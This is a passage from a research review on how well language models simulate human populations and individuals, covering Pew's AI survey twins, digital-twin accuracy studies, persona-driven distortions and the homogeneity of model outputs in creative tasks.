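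Suresh told the models in some runs that the student was short of time, and in others that there were also distractions. GPT-5 and Gemini still got everything right, and Claude's scores did not change. Bini and colleagues told their 12 models to think of themselves as real-world retail investors. The share of rational answers to the preference questions fell by 3.9 percentage points, and answers to the belief questions did not change significantly. Collins and colleagues could instruct o3 to judge games more like an optimal player, but found it harder to make GPT-5 judge them like a novice. In Shapira and colleagues' bargaining games, asking models to predict what a human would do did not close the gap between post-trained and base models.

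Describing people's typical mistakes to a model may make its answers more human-like than giving it a role does. Bini and colleagues gave their models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told them to avoid the errors it described. On three questions about risk, rational answers instead fell by about 29% and human-like answers rose by about 20%. This suggests that a detailed account of human behaviour can influence models more than a label such as "retail investor". But researchers can write such an account only if they already know the typical mistakes, and it would push every simulated person towards the same ones.

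## How closely do current models reproduce real populations and individuals?

To create a digital twin, researchers give a model one real person's survey or interview responses, rather than general accounts of human behaviour, and ask it to answer new questions as that person would. If the real people answer the same questions, researchers can compare each twin's answers with that person's, and the whole set of twins with the population.

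### Pew's twins of its own panellists

In the first half of 2026, Pew Research Center tried to reproduce three of its own surveys using AI twins of the people who had taken them. Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the twins' results were off by an average of 12 percentage points over nearly 300 questions.

Pew Research Center gave each twin its panellist's age, race, income, religious attendance, party and recent votes, plus 71 answers from a 2025 survey of political attitudes, such as whether most people can be trusted. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 added an "expert reflection" on each person, a short note on what a social scientist might infer from the profile. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then answered the survey questions one at a time, in the order the panellist had seen them, with its earlier answers in the prompt. There were 6,700 twins for the January survey,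 3,398 for March and 4,981 for April.

For comparison, if half the public holds a view, a random poll of 11 people would misjudge that share by about 12 points on average. Polling more people would reduce this error, but adding more twins would not help much, because their errors come mostly from the model. Smith also found that the twins' errors were larger for some groups, at 16.1 points for Republicans and 15.1 for Black adults. SimBench had already shown that models predict political and religious groups less well than the whole population.

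The twins disagreed with one another far less than people do, as these examples from Pew Research Center show.

| Answer | U.S. adults | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| China benefits more than the United States from their trade | 42% | 98% |
| India has been getting stronger in recent years | 30% | 88% |
| Iran's influence has stayed the same | 33% | 92% |
| "Keeps his promises" describes Donald Trump not at all well | 40% | 3% |
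| Has visited ten or more foreign countries | 13% | 1% |

On trade with China, 10% of adults said the United States benefits more, 24% said both benefit equally and 19% weren't sure. The twins' total variation distance from the public on this question was about 0.56, almost as large as the 0.58 for a model that always gives the most common answer. Across the surveys, 47% of questions had at least one answer that no twin chose, although human respondents chose every answer at least once.

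The twins often left out the strongest answers. On Trump's promises, 53% of twins chose "very well" or "fairly well", compared with 38% of adults, but the bigger failure was that almost no twins expressed a firmly negative view. Extreme answers were also missing from questions about habits. No twin reported sleeping four hours or less, or ten hours or more, though 7% of adults do. But the twins were more likely than people to call several national issues a "very big problem".

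Although the twins' answers varied less overall, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) notes that they tended to exaggerate differences between groups. When Pew Research Center asked whether the conflict with Iran that began in February 2026 would make the Iranian people worse off, 56% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans thought it would, compared with 94% and 13% of their twins. The gap was therefore 81 points among the twins instead of 39. But the twins understated the gap when Pew asked whether it is acceptable for immigration officers to cover their faces while working, so stereotyping by party can't explain both results. On that question, 67% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats found it acceptable, compared with 35% and 1% of their twins, which reduced the gap from 56 points to 34.

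### Two models, two different publics

Pew Research Center ran the January survey on Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1. Opus, the newer model, had a slightly lower average error, at 11.4 points compared with 13.3. Pew attaches more importance to how differently the two models portrayed the country. They came closest to the public on almost entirely different questions.

| Answer | U.S. adults | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
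|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69% | 70% | 100% |
| There are clear solutions to most big issues | 56% | 25% | 57% |
| Abortion should be legal in all or most cases | 60% | 62% | 48% |
| Approve of Trump very strongly (his 2024 voters only) | 65% | 46% | 88% |

GPT-5.1 tended to choose the ends of a scale and Opus the middle. For instance, 68% of real adults were concerned about the price of petrol, evenly split between "very" and "somewhat". Nearly all of both models' respondents were concerned, but most of GPT-5.1's were very concerned and most of Opus's only somewhat. On questions about party politics, GPT-5.1's Republicans were fervent Trump supporters, while far more of Opus's held mixed or moderate views. A campaign that relied on GPT-5.1 would have overestimated how firmly Trump's voters supported him, and one that relied on Opus would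 have underestimated it.

A model can also get the majority right and the distribution wrong. Opus came within two points on the share who want abortion legal in all or most cases, whereas GPT-5.1 was off by 12. But Opus put the share who want it illegal in all cases at zero, when 11% of adults hold that view, and the share who want it legal in all cases at 13% instead of 23%. Over all four answers, the two models were about equally far from the public, with a total variation distance of 0.21 for Opus and 0.20 for GPT-5.1.

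This is a single comparison between two companies' models, so it is weak evidence about progress over time. Pew Research Center also set both models to a low level of reasoning. Pew acknowledges that newer models or better ways of building the twins could reduce the errors.

### Opinions that go together too neatly

A simulated population could match the real percentages on every question and still combine opinions in ways that real people don't. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle et al., 2023) gave early reason for optimism. As *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) describes the result, GPT-3 could take on the backgrounds of American voters and reproduce both their opinions and the complex correlations between their attitudes, demographics and behaviour. Argyle and colleagues called this "algorithmic fidelity". The original GPT-3 was a base model, whereas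 most later tests have used assistants, which may be one reason the later tests found worse results.

Shi and Haupt tested whether models could reproduce the views of professional philosophers with the same fidelity. Philosophers' views on different questions are often correlated. For example, those who believe that everything is physical also tend to be atheists. Shi and Haupt collected the public profiles of 277 philosophers, including their specialisms, interests and doctoral training, and had seven models answer 100 survey questions as each philosopher. The models were GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four small open models, including a copy of Llama 3.1 that they had trained on philosophers' answers.

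The philosophers' answers varied more than any model's, with an average variance per question 1.4 to 2.4 times as large. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which preserved the most variance, gave every simulated philosopher the same answer on ten questions.

The variation that remained depended too much on specialism. In a full survey of 1,785 philosophers, the strongest correlation between a background attribute and a position was 0.29, whereas each model's strongest correlation was between 0.66 and 0.93. Some of the models' associations were real, such as that specialists in the philosophy of religion are much more likely than other philosophers to be theists. But specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason, and in the models' answers that gap averaged 69 points.

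Low variance alone strengthens such correlations. If the gap between specialists and everyone else stays the same while the total variance falls by a factor of k, the correlation rises by a factor of √k. With the variance loss Shi and Haupt measured, a correlation of 0.29 would become 0.34 to 0.45. Chance also raises the largest correlation in a small sample, which was 0.57 among the 277 real philosophers. The models exceeded all of these figures, which suggests that they also exaggerated the gaps, as they did with the ancient philosophers.

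The simulated philosophers' opinions on different questions were also too closely correlated. Shi and Haupt used principal component analysis, which finds combinations of questions whose answers tend to vary together. The six strongest combinations explained 22.4% of the variation among real philosophers but 28% to 34% among simulated ones. The main division among real philosophers involved questions in logic, metaphysics and the philosophy of mind. In GPT-4o, it involved mostly questions about consciousness and the mind, and in Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions about the mind and God. A researcher studying these simulated philosophers would overestimate how neatly philosophical views group by topic.

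Training Llama on philosophers' answers brought the overall strength of its correlations closer to the human pattern, but made its answers even less varied. On 15 questions, it gave the same answer for every philosopher.

The human data in this comparison are sparse. On average, only about 53 of the 277 philosophers answered each question, and fewer answered both questions in any given pair. The correlations between their answers are therefore noisy and hard for any model to match. Philosophers also chose which questions to answer, and those who skipped a question may have had no firm view on it. If so, those who answered could be more divided than the whole profession, which would make the models' loss of variance look larger than it is.

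### Do twins match their originals?

Park and colleagues (2024) reported an encouraging early result for individuals in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They built AI twins of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews and reported a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. Relative accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers when they retake the survey.

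*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) points out that the interview data aren't public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews had already covered the survey's topics, which would make the answers easier to predict. Another team released Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and background. Digital twins made from it predicted people's answers with 72% accuracy, which is 88% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own earlier answers. But that team tested its twins on well-known surveys and experiments, which the models might have seen in training, and didn't compare the twins with simpler simulations.

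Peng and colleagues invited the people in Twin-2K-500 back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes on subjects ranging from politics and privacy to luxury goods and hiring by algorithm. To simulate a twin of each person, they gave GPT-4.1 that person's earlier answers and asked it the same questions from the new studies. In separate runs, they gave the model only 14 demographic facts about each person, or no personal information.

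| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83. Guesses near the middle of the scale can score well without any information about the person. If people's answers were spread evenly along a scale, a model that always chose the midpoint would score 0.75. Adding over 500 of a person's answers to 14 demographic facts did not significantly improve the twin's accuracy.

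The twins look better still when their accuracy is measured relative to people's own consistency. The figures for Twin-2K-500 imply that people reproduce their own answers with about 82% accuracy. If that held in the new studies, the twins' relative accuracy would be 91%, but demographic facts alone would also score 91%, and random answers would score 77%.

Correlation, the more demanding test, measures whether the people who gave higher answers on an outcome also had twins that gave higher answers. The detailed records did help here, raising the average correlation from 0.145 to 0.197, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people. Peng and colleagues give an example of how correlation can improve while accuracy doesn't. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. With demographics alone, both twins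 answer 3. With the full record, they answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but still leaves each twin off by one point.

Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation because they calculated it across questions for each person. If nearly everyone rates education spending as important and an obscure subsidy as unimportant, a twin that gives the average answer to each question will correlate strongly with every individual, even if all the twins are identical. That measure can't show whether a twin has captured what distinguishes the person it models from other people.

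Changing the model made little difference. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the Twin-2K-500 data, and Centaur, which was trained on human responses in experiments. The best correlation, 0.232, came from ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. In Psych-201's persona test, background details also hardly improved predictions of individuals.

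These results weaken Park and colleagues' conclusion but don't refute it. Peng and colleagues built their twins from questionnaires with mostly fixed answers, and a two-hour interview may give a model more information about a person. The original data remains private, so nobody can use it to settle the question.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also identified five ways the twins distorted the people they simulated. They had not planned these analyses in advance, so the results are more tentative than the main figures.

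They call one distortion insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was closer to the answer the model gave with no personal information (0.175 of the scale away) than to the answer of the person it simulated (0.252 away).

The second is stereotyping. The twins' answers were even closer to those of the model given only demographic facts, at a distance of 0.132. Peng and colleagues infer that the twins relied mainly on demographics and little on the rest of the record.

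Both comparisons overstate the problem because people's answers reflect passing moods and careless clicks that no twin can predict. Even a perfect twin that always gave the person's usual answer would vary less than the real person, and its answer might well be closer to another model's than to the one the person gave that day. The better evidence for these two distortions is that full records didn't improve accuracy and raised the correlation only slightly.

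The twins also showed representation bias, meaning they were more accurate for some groups than for others, including people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics or moderate religious attendance. The result for moderates may partly follow from the lack of variety in the twins' answers, since a twin that stays near the model's usual answer will be furthest from people with unusual views. The result for education and income fits the common suspicion that training text over-represents some groups, though the study can't confirm this.

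Peng and colleagues call the fourth distortion ideological bias. The twins trusted other people more than the people they were modelled on did, and were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare and more supportive of government regulation of fees. They were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and found targeted advertising less intrusive. But when they rated creative ideas, they marked ideas down for coming from humans. These errors push the averages in one direction, so they would remain even in a simulation with the right amount of disagreement.

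The last distortion, hyper-rationality, resembles the behaviour of reasoning models in games, although GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model. On questions with correct answers, the twins tended to display perfect knowledge. They also didn't show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. In a classic published experiment, the twins strongly tended to stick with whatever option was already selected (the default effect), but they showed no such tendency in a new experiment. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned the classic result from its training text. If so, researchers who validate their twins only on famous experiments will overestimate the twins' accuracy.

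### Following a persona too closely

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Chameleon's Limit* that following instructions more faithfully can make a model's simulated crowd less realistic. They gave eight models the same 1,144 invented personas, each with 26 attributes, and had them complete a personality questionnaire of 44 statements. They compared the answers with those of 2,058 people from Twin-2K-500.

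Xiao and colleagues tested eight models on personas that each had a low, neutral or high level of traits such as extraversion. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between the assigned level and the questionnaire score. Five models had a correlation above 0.9, and in those five the "high" and "low" personas scored 7.7 to 13.7 standard deviations apart. A model can score well on this measure by exaggerating the difference between the two groups.

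Xiao and colleagues compare these gaps with the usual differences between groups of people, which are 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations. That comparison is unfair because they defined their groups by the trait itself. If people's scores follow a normal distribution, the top and bottom thirds differ by about 4.1 standard deviations. The most faithful models produced gaps roughly two to three times that size, which is still a serious distortion.

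The researchers measured how much of the real variety a simulation included by the share of real people whose pattern of answers was similar to that of at least one simulated person. The best model, Qwen3-4B, reached 80%. Qwen3-32B followed its personas more closely but reached only 64%. Adding personas or turning off the model's reasoning hardly helped. Models that followed their personas less closely did not always score higher, however. MiniMax-M2-Her, a role-play model, followed its personas least and reached only 6%, because its answers varied a lot but in ways that real people's don't.

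Training models for role-play made the crowd's answers less varied. After training on literary characters, a Llama model's share fell from 47% to 16%, and 84% of its answers were the neutral midpoint. Similar training lowered Qwen3-32B's share from 64% to 56%.

How much a persona matters also depends on the task. When the models judged moral scenarios, a persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers, in sharp contrast to the party gaps among Pew's twins. Xiao and colleagues had no human answers to compare with, so the study could not show whether this effect is too small. Most of their models were open ones with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it is unknown whether larger commercial models exaggerate personality in the same way.

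### What the defenders reply

One defence of synthetic surveys is that they work on stable questions that pollsters ask often. Morris, Leff and Enns are critics of the method, but their paper *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* provides some support for this defence. Their simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress, but it was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Newer models and combinations of models didn't help.

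Pew's results count against this defence. The three surveys contained more than 120 questions that Pew had asked before, and the average error on them was 12 points, the same as on all the questions. On one of them, presidential approval, Pew measured Trump's approval at 37% in January 2026 and 34% in April, but the twins' figure was 46% both times. Pew had last found approval that high in early 2025, when it was 47%. Perhaps the model was reproducing year-old opinion from its training text. Such a simulation would do well on familiar questions until opinion changed, but detecting change is one of the main reasons to run a poll.

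People contradict themselves, so no twin could match them perfectly, but this inconsistency can't account for errors of this size. In the study of choices between lives, people's choices had a correlation of 0.489 with their own choices four weeks later. If the people in Peng and colleagues' studies were equally inconsistent, a twin that reproduced their stable preferences exactly would have a correlation of √0.489, or about 0.70, with their answers. The twins' actual correlation was 0.20. Inconsistency explains errors about populations even less well, because random changes of mind mostly cancel out. If some people move from "dissatisfied" to "satisfied" on a second asking and about as many move the other way, the total hardly changes.

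A better reply is that twins are the wrong method, since models usually estimate a group's answers better than they imitate its members, as Pew acknowledges. Pew used twins so that it could break the results down by group and see where the model went wrong. The 12-point error it found with them doesn't show how accurately Opus 4.6 could estimate Americans' answers directly. But a company that sells simulated individuals can't use this defence.

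Many of the organisations that publish such results have money at stake. Morris and colleagues published their report through Verasight, which sells surveys of its own human panel. Prolific, whose members took part in Peng and colleagues' studies, earns its income by supplying human participants to researchers. Both companies would lose business if twins replaced people. Pew doesn't sell surveys in this way, but surveys are central to its work, and it says that measuring public opinion requires speaking to the public. Other companies stand to gain if twins are adopted, including Simile, which grew out of Park and colleagues' work and has raised $100 million, according to Peng and colleagues. StatSocial claims in *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* that its own twins have an average error of 3.3 points, compared with 5 to 6 points for ordinary online panels.

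The design of a test matters more than who paid for it. Peng and colleagues registered their studies in advance and released their data and code, so others can check the results. StatSocial compared its twins with published results from Pew, Gallup and Nielsen, which may have been in a model's training data. Pew started its March and April simulations the day after each survey closed, so the answers could not have been in any model's training data.

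## Do models keep the variety of human taste in open-ended work?

Pew's twins chose from answers a pollster had written, but most requests to an assistant come without a list of options. A request for a slogan, a short story or party ideas could have thousands of good answers, and people with different tastes will want different ones. Variety is harder to measure here because nobody can list all the valid answers and count how many people prefer each.

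In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) searched WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots, and used GPT-4o to pick out 26,070 requests that allow many good answers. About 58% asked for creative content and 15% for brainstorming. They then chose 100 requests and drew 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail.

They compared answers using an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when the answers are unrelated. In 79% of cases, one model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Randomly paired answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

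Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which come from companies in different countries, scored 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

### How alike are two different ideas?

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing what two different ideas would score. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using answers from 43 of the original models. They paired answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 when a language model sorted the ideas and 0.72 when the researchers grouped answers by their embeddings.

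Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, depending on the method. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request did, under a sampling method meant to increase variety. Much of the similarity they measured therefore comes from answering the same question in the same language at a similar length. But their pairs still passed the threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

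The two teams also disagree about the best-known example, the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers in two dimensions and saw a large group about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Of the original models' answers, 90.2% used the river and 3.3% the weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the same request to 15 newer models, the shares were 80.5% and 13.6%. They conclude that the answers form one dominant metaphor and a long tail of rare ones, rather than two clusters.

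That corrects the description but hardly makes the models' answers look more varied. Most of the rare metaphors came from answers that listed several, and 26 of the 37 metaphors never appeared alone. The answers that gave only one metaphor were less varied than if they had been split evenly between two. However, time was an unusually favourable example for Jiang and colleagues, because it was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

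Neither team knows how people would have answered. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people might favour it heavily too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers, but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. *Artificial Hivemind* is therefore good evidence that models repeat themselves and one another, but it can't show that their answers are less varied than people's.

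### Creativity tests with people for comparison

In *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, Wenger and Kenett (2026) made that comparison with three standard tests. Their preprint, *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), gives the details. In the Alternative Uses Test, people list creative uses for an object such as a fork. In Forward Flow, they start from a word and write a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the one before. In the Divergent Association Task, they name ten nouns as unrelated to each other as possible.

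The researchers tested 102 people and 22 models, but their main comparison used only seven models, each from a different company. They scored originality by how far an answer's meaning was from the prompt or from the other words in the list. They scored variety by the distance between different respondents' answers, measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity.

| Test | Originality, models / people | Distance between respondents, models / people | Effect size for distance |
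|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.711 / 0.696 | 0.459 / 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 / 0.637 | 0.534 / 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Divergent Association | 0.801 / 0.753 | 0.665 / 0.819 | 1.4 |

The models were slightly more original than people on two tests and less original on the third, Forward Flow. On all three, the models' answers were much more alike than people's answers. If the distances follow normal distributions with equal spread, an effect size of 2.2 means two people's answers are further apart than two models' answers about 94% of the time.

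Shared habits of phrasing explain some of the gap. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses, the effect size on Alternative Uses fell from 2.2 to 1.1, which is still large. The exact effect sizes are uncertain because seven models form only 21 pairs. The models also all received the same plain instructions. Real users add their own details and preferences to a request, which could make the answers they get more varied.

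Other studies disagree on how models compare with the average person. Huang, Liu and Yang's review, *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (2026), found that models beat the average person in most comparisons but do not beat the most creative people. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, cite a study of 9,198 people, who scored slightly higher than models on the Divergent Association Task. They also cite a study in which "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of models' lists of unrelated words. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (2026) found that scores rise with model size, but by less and less.

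Patel, Wenger and colleagues tested whether newer models are more alike than older ones. They compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, pairing models from different companies that came out at around the same time. On Alternative Uses, the average distance between paired models fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests, it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

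The direction of the change was the same no matter how the researchers chose a model to represent each company, but the change on real requests was small. Answer length could explain part of the larger decline. Patel and colleagues did not hold length constant, and in Wenger and Kenett's experiment a prompt that produced longer answers also produced more similar ones.

The cause is also unclear. According to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, Wenger suspects that models resemble one another because companies train them on roughly the same internet text. If so, base models should resemble one another too. But Wenger and Kenett tested only finished assistants, so their results don't show how much of the resemblance comes from the text and how much from post-training.

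### Ten good stories with one plot

Individual answers can improve while the collection gets worse. Suppose ten readers each love a different kind of story. One magazine prints ten stories, one of each kind, and every reader gives 9 out of 10 to their favourite kind and 6 to the rest, for an average of 6.3. A second magazine prints ten versions of the same well-made story about a lighthouse keeper, and every reader gives each version 8.

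The second magazine is better for a reader who opens it to a random story (8 against 6.3), but the first is better for a reader who looks through the whole issue and picks one story (9 against 8). Replacing one of the first magazine's stories with the lighthouse story raises its average from 6.3 to 6.47, but one reader loses their favourite.

An editor who scores stories one at a time would approve every such replacement, because a story's individual score doesn't measure how much it differs from the others. Writers face a similar problem. Wenger and Kenett describe an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which writers who used GPT-4 produced more creative stories than writers working alone, but their stories were more alike. Each writer had a good reason to use the model, even though it made the collection less varied.

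In training, developers also use reward models and AI judges to score answers one at a time. Jiang and colleagues tested how well such scores match human taste. For 50 of their requests, they collected 18,750 ratings of single answers and 12,500 choices between two answers. Twenty-five people judged each item, and they often disagreed about which answer was better.

The researchers then scored the same answers with 56 language models, six reward models and four AI judges. Each language model's score measured how predictable the answer's text was to that model. All three kinds of score matched the average human rating less well when people rated the answers as similarly good, and when people disagreed most. A reward model that scores one of two equally liked answers higher could narrow the range of answers a model gives.

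Some of that drop would occur even if the scores were equally accurate everywhere, because correlations are usually weaker when the values cover a narrow range. Answers that people rate as similarly good have similar average ratings by definition, and ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 always average 3.

The test also reveals little about whether a model can recognise disagreement, because a divisive answer and a dull one can get the same average rating, just as they can get the same single score from a reward model. SimBench did test whether models could predict the whole spread of ratings, and even the best models it tested failed on jokes.

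### Can users get the variety back?

The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often. Dolan reports that when Wenger and Kenett did this, answers became more varied but soon turned into gibberish. Jiang and colleagues combined a high temperature with min-p sampling, which rules out unlikely words more strictly when the model is confident. Extreme repetition fell, but 61% of similarity scores were still above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the human ratings collected by min-p's inventors show no gain in variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other remedies.

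Jiang and colleagues overstate when they call even their ordinary settings "maximally aggressive sampling". At each step, those settings removed the least likely words, which together made up about a tenth of the probability, so the models' answers were somewhat less varied than their full probabilities would have produced.

Changing the prompt works better. Wenger and Kenett told models to be novel and bold and promised them $200 for the highest score. The average distance between models on Alternative Uses rose from 0.459 to 0.576, closing about 42% of the gap with people, and originality rose too. More variety therefore doesn't always mean lower quality, though this measure of originality doesn't check whether an idea would work. A prompt that asked for bland, unoriginal answers also raised the distance, to 0.492, so part of the gain may come from changing the prompt in any way.

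Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the prompt on 15 models. One told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. Under the strongest rewordings, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34%. Embedding measures of variety rose sharply, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The labelling model also failed to classify about twice as many answers as before, so the rewordings may have produced new ideas that it missed, or just stranger wording.

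Mixing models helps only if they favour different answers. If one model uses a river in 90% of its metaphors and another in 70%, an equal mixture uses it in 80%. Wenger and Kenett found almost no benefit from using different companies' models. The average distance between answers on Alternative Uses was 0.445 for models from different companies and 0.441 for five versions of Llama.

Jiang and colleagues want developers to train for variety so that users don't have to adjust settings, while Schaeffer and colleagues point out that companies could reword prompts behind the scenes at little cost. But more varied output doesn't necessarily match human variety, as the scrambled sentences in the colour experiment showed. No one has yet compared the output from any of these remedies with the range of stories or metaphors that people would choose.

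### From similar models to similar people

In the opinion paper *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue that people who use the same models may come to write, see the world and reason more alike. They describe a feedback loop in which models tend to produce common patterns, hundreds of millions of people adopt the models' wording and ideas, and the resulting text helps to train the next models.

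The evidence is strongest for what people produce while using a model. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes a preprint by de Rooij and Biskjaer that combined 19 studies comparing people who used AI with people who did not. The AI users' ideas, designs and texts were more alike, especially when they were solving a defined problem, such as improving public transport. The effect was small but statistically significant outside the laboratory.

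Editing with AI also makes people's writing styles more alike. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Dehghani and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts and found that AI rewriting kept the main content but reduced the variance in writing complexity by 21% to 50% (about 11% to 29% in standard deviation). Variety in published writing also dropped sharply when ChatGPT appeared, according to Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), although the timing alone doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the drop.

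These findings don't show that people think more alike once they stop using the model. A few of the studies that de Rooij and Biskjaer combined gave people a new task afterwards, and their ideas remained more alike, but the researchers call this evidence preliminary. Sourati and colleagues cite an experiment in which people wrote about social media with a model designed to take a side, then moved towards its view in a survey. Because the bias was deliberate, the result may not apply to ordinary assistants.

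Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that no long-term studies have tracked how people's reasoning changes with heavy AI use. They also accept that some standardisation is useful, for example in making communication easier. De Rooij and Biskjaer compare the effect to fixation, the long-known tendency to produce ideas close to an example one has seen. They compared AI users with people working alone, so their analysis can't show how much of the similarity would also appear if everyone had read the same book of examples.

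## Which data record how people differ?

Rewording prompts and adding personas recover only part of the variety in people's answers. Developers could instead train models on records of how people's answers differ. Web text already contains many such records, and researchers have collected more from surveys, experiments and ratings of chatbots, but each of these sources leaves something out.

| Kind of data | What it records | What it mostly misses |
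|---|---|---|
| Web text | Opinions and reasons in people's own words | Who the writer is; people who rarely write online |
| Survey percentages | How a described group divides on a fixed question | Reasons; how one person's answers fit together |
| Transcripts of experiments | One person's choices, in order | Most political and moral opinions; often the person's background |
| Ratings from identified people | Which of several AI answers each person prefers | Views that none of the answers expressed |
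| Long interviews | One person's history, opinions and reasons | Large numbers of people |

The mix of opinions in web text can differ from the mix among people. Suppose the 3.9% of Americans who said education spending should not be increased wrote about it five times as often as everyone else. Their view would then make up about 17% of a model's training text on the question.

Web text also rarely links an opinion to the writer's social group, as Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*. A model can therefore learn that people disagree about school spending without learning which groups hold which view. Some researchers have trained models on posts from particular online communities. These communities steadily produce new text, but many groups barely appear in it.

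### Survey percentages

Suh and colleagues instead trained four base models on survey results. Their dataset, SubPOP, contains 3,362 questions and about 70,000 records, each showing how one group, such as people living in the American South, answered one question. They used 3,229 of the questions, all from Pew's American Trends Panel, to train the models to give each answer a probability matching the share of the group that chose it. They then tested the models on about 500 questions from other Pew surveys and 133 from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

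The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between people's answers and those of the largest model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. The last row gives the distance between a random resample of the respondents and the full sample.

| Source of the prediction | Other Pew surveys | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3 with the best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
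| Llama 3 after training on SubPOP | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Training reduced the error by 32% on the Pew questions and 40% on the General Social Survey, so the model had learned more than Pew's style of question. Suh and colleagues report reductions of up to 46% on the Pew questions, but the averages they give for the four models work out to reductions of 32% to 40%.

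The improvement also carried over to groups outside the training data. Training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model closed an average of 46.7% of the gap between prompting and the resampled respondents for the 22 groups in the training data, and about 43% for other groups. The training data included no age groups, yet the improvement for them averaged 44.7%.

A model could improve for every group just by learning how Americans in general answer surveys, so Suh and colleagues checked whether it mattered which group the prompt named. Among people, groups with similar levels of education give similar answers. The model's predictions didn't show this pattern before training but did afterward, even though the training data covered only two of the six education levels. Training therefore taught the model to make some use of a group's description, but the average improvements don't show how much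 of the gain came from that.

More data would help, but with diminishing returns. Training on a random quarter of SubPOP gave 72% to 78% of the improvement from training on the full dataset. Suh and colleagues estimate that a dataset 25 times as large would lower the error of one 7-billion-parameter model from 0.096 to 0.07. That would take about 80,000 questions if the groups stayed the same. Their estimate extends a trend they measured over only a fourfold increase in data.

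Percentages for separate groups also don't show the views of people who belong to two groups at once. A population might have equal numbers of young women, older women, young men and older men. If 60% of women, 40% of men, 60% of young people and 40% of older people support a policy, support among young women could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. Researchers can estimate the actual figure from pollsters' original records if those include enough young women. But Hu and colleagues left groups defined by more than one trait out of SimBench because even its large surveys had too few people in each.

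### Centaur and the record of choices

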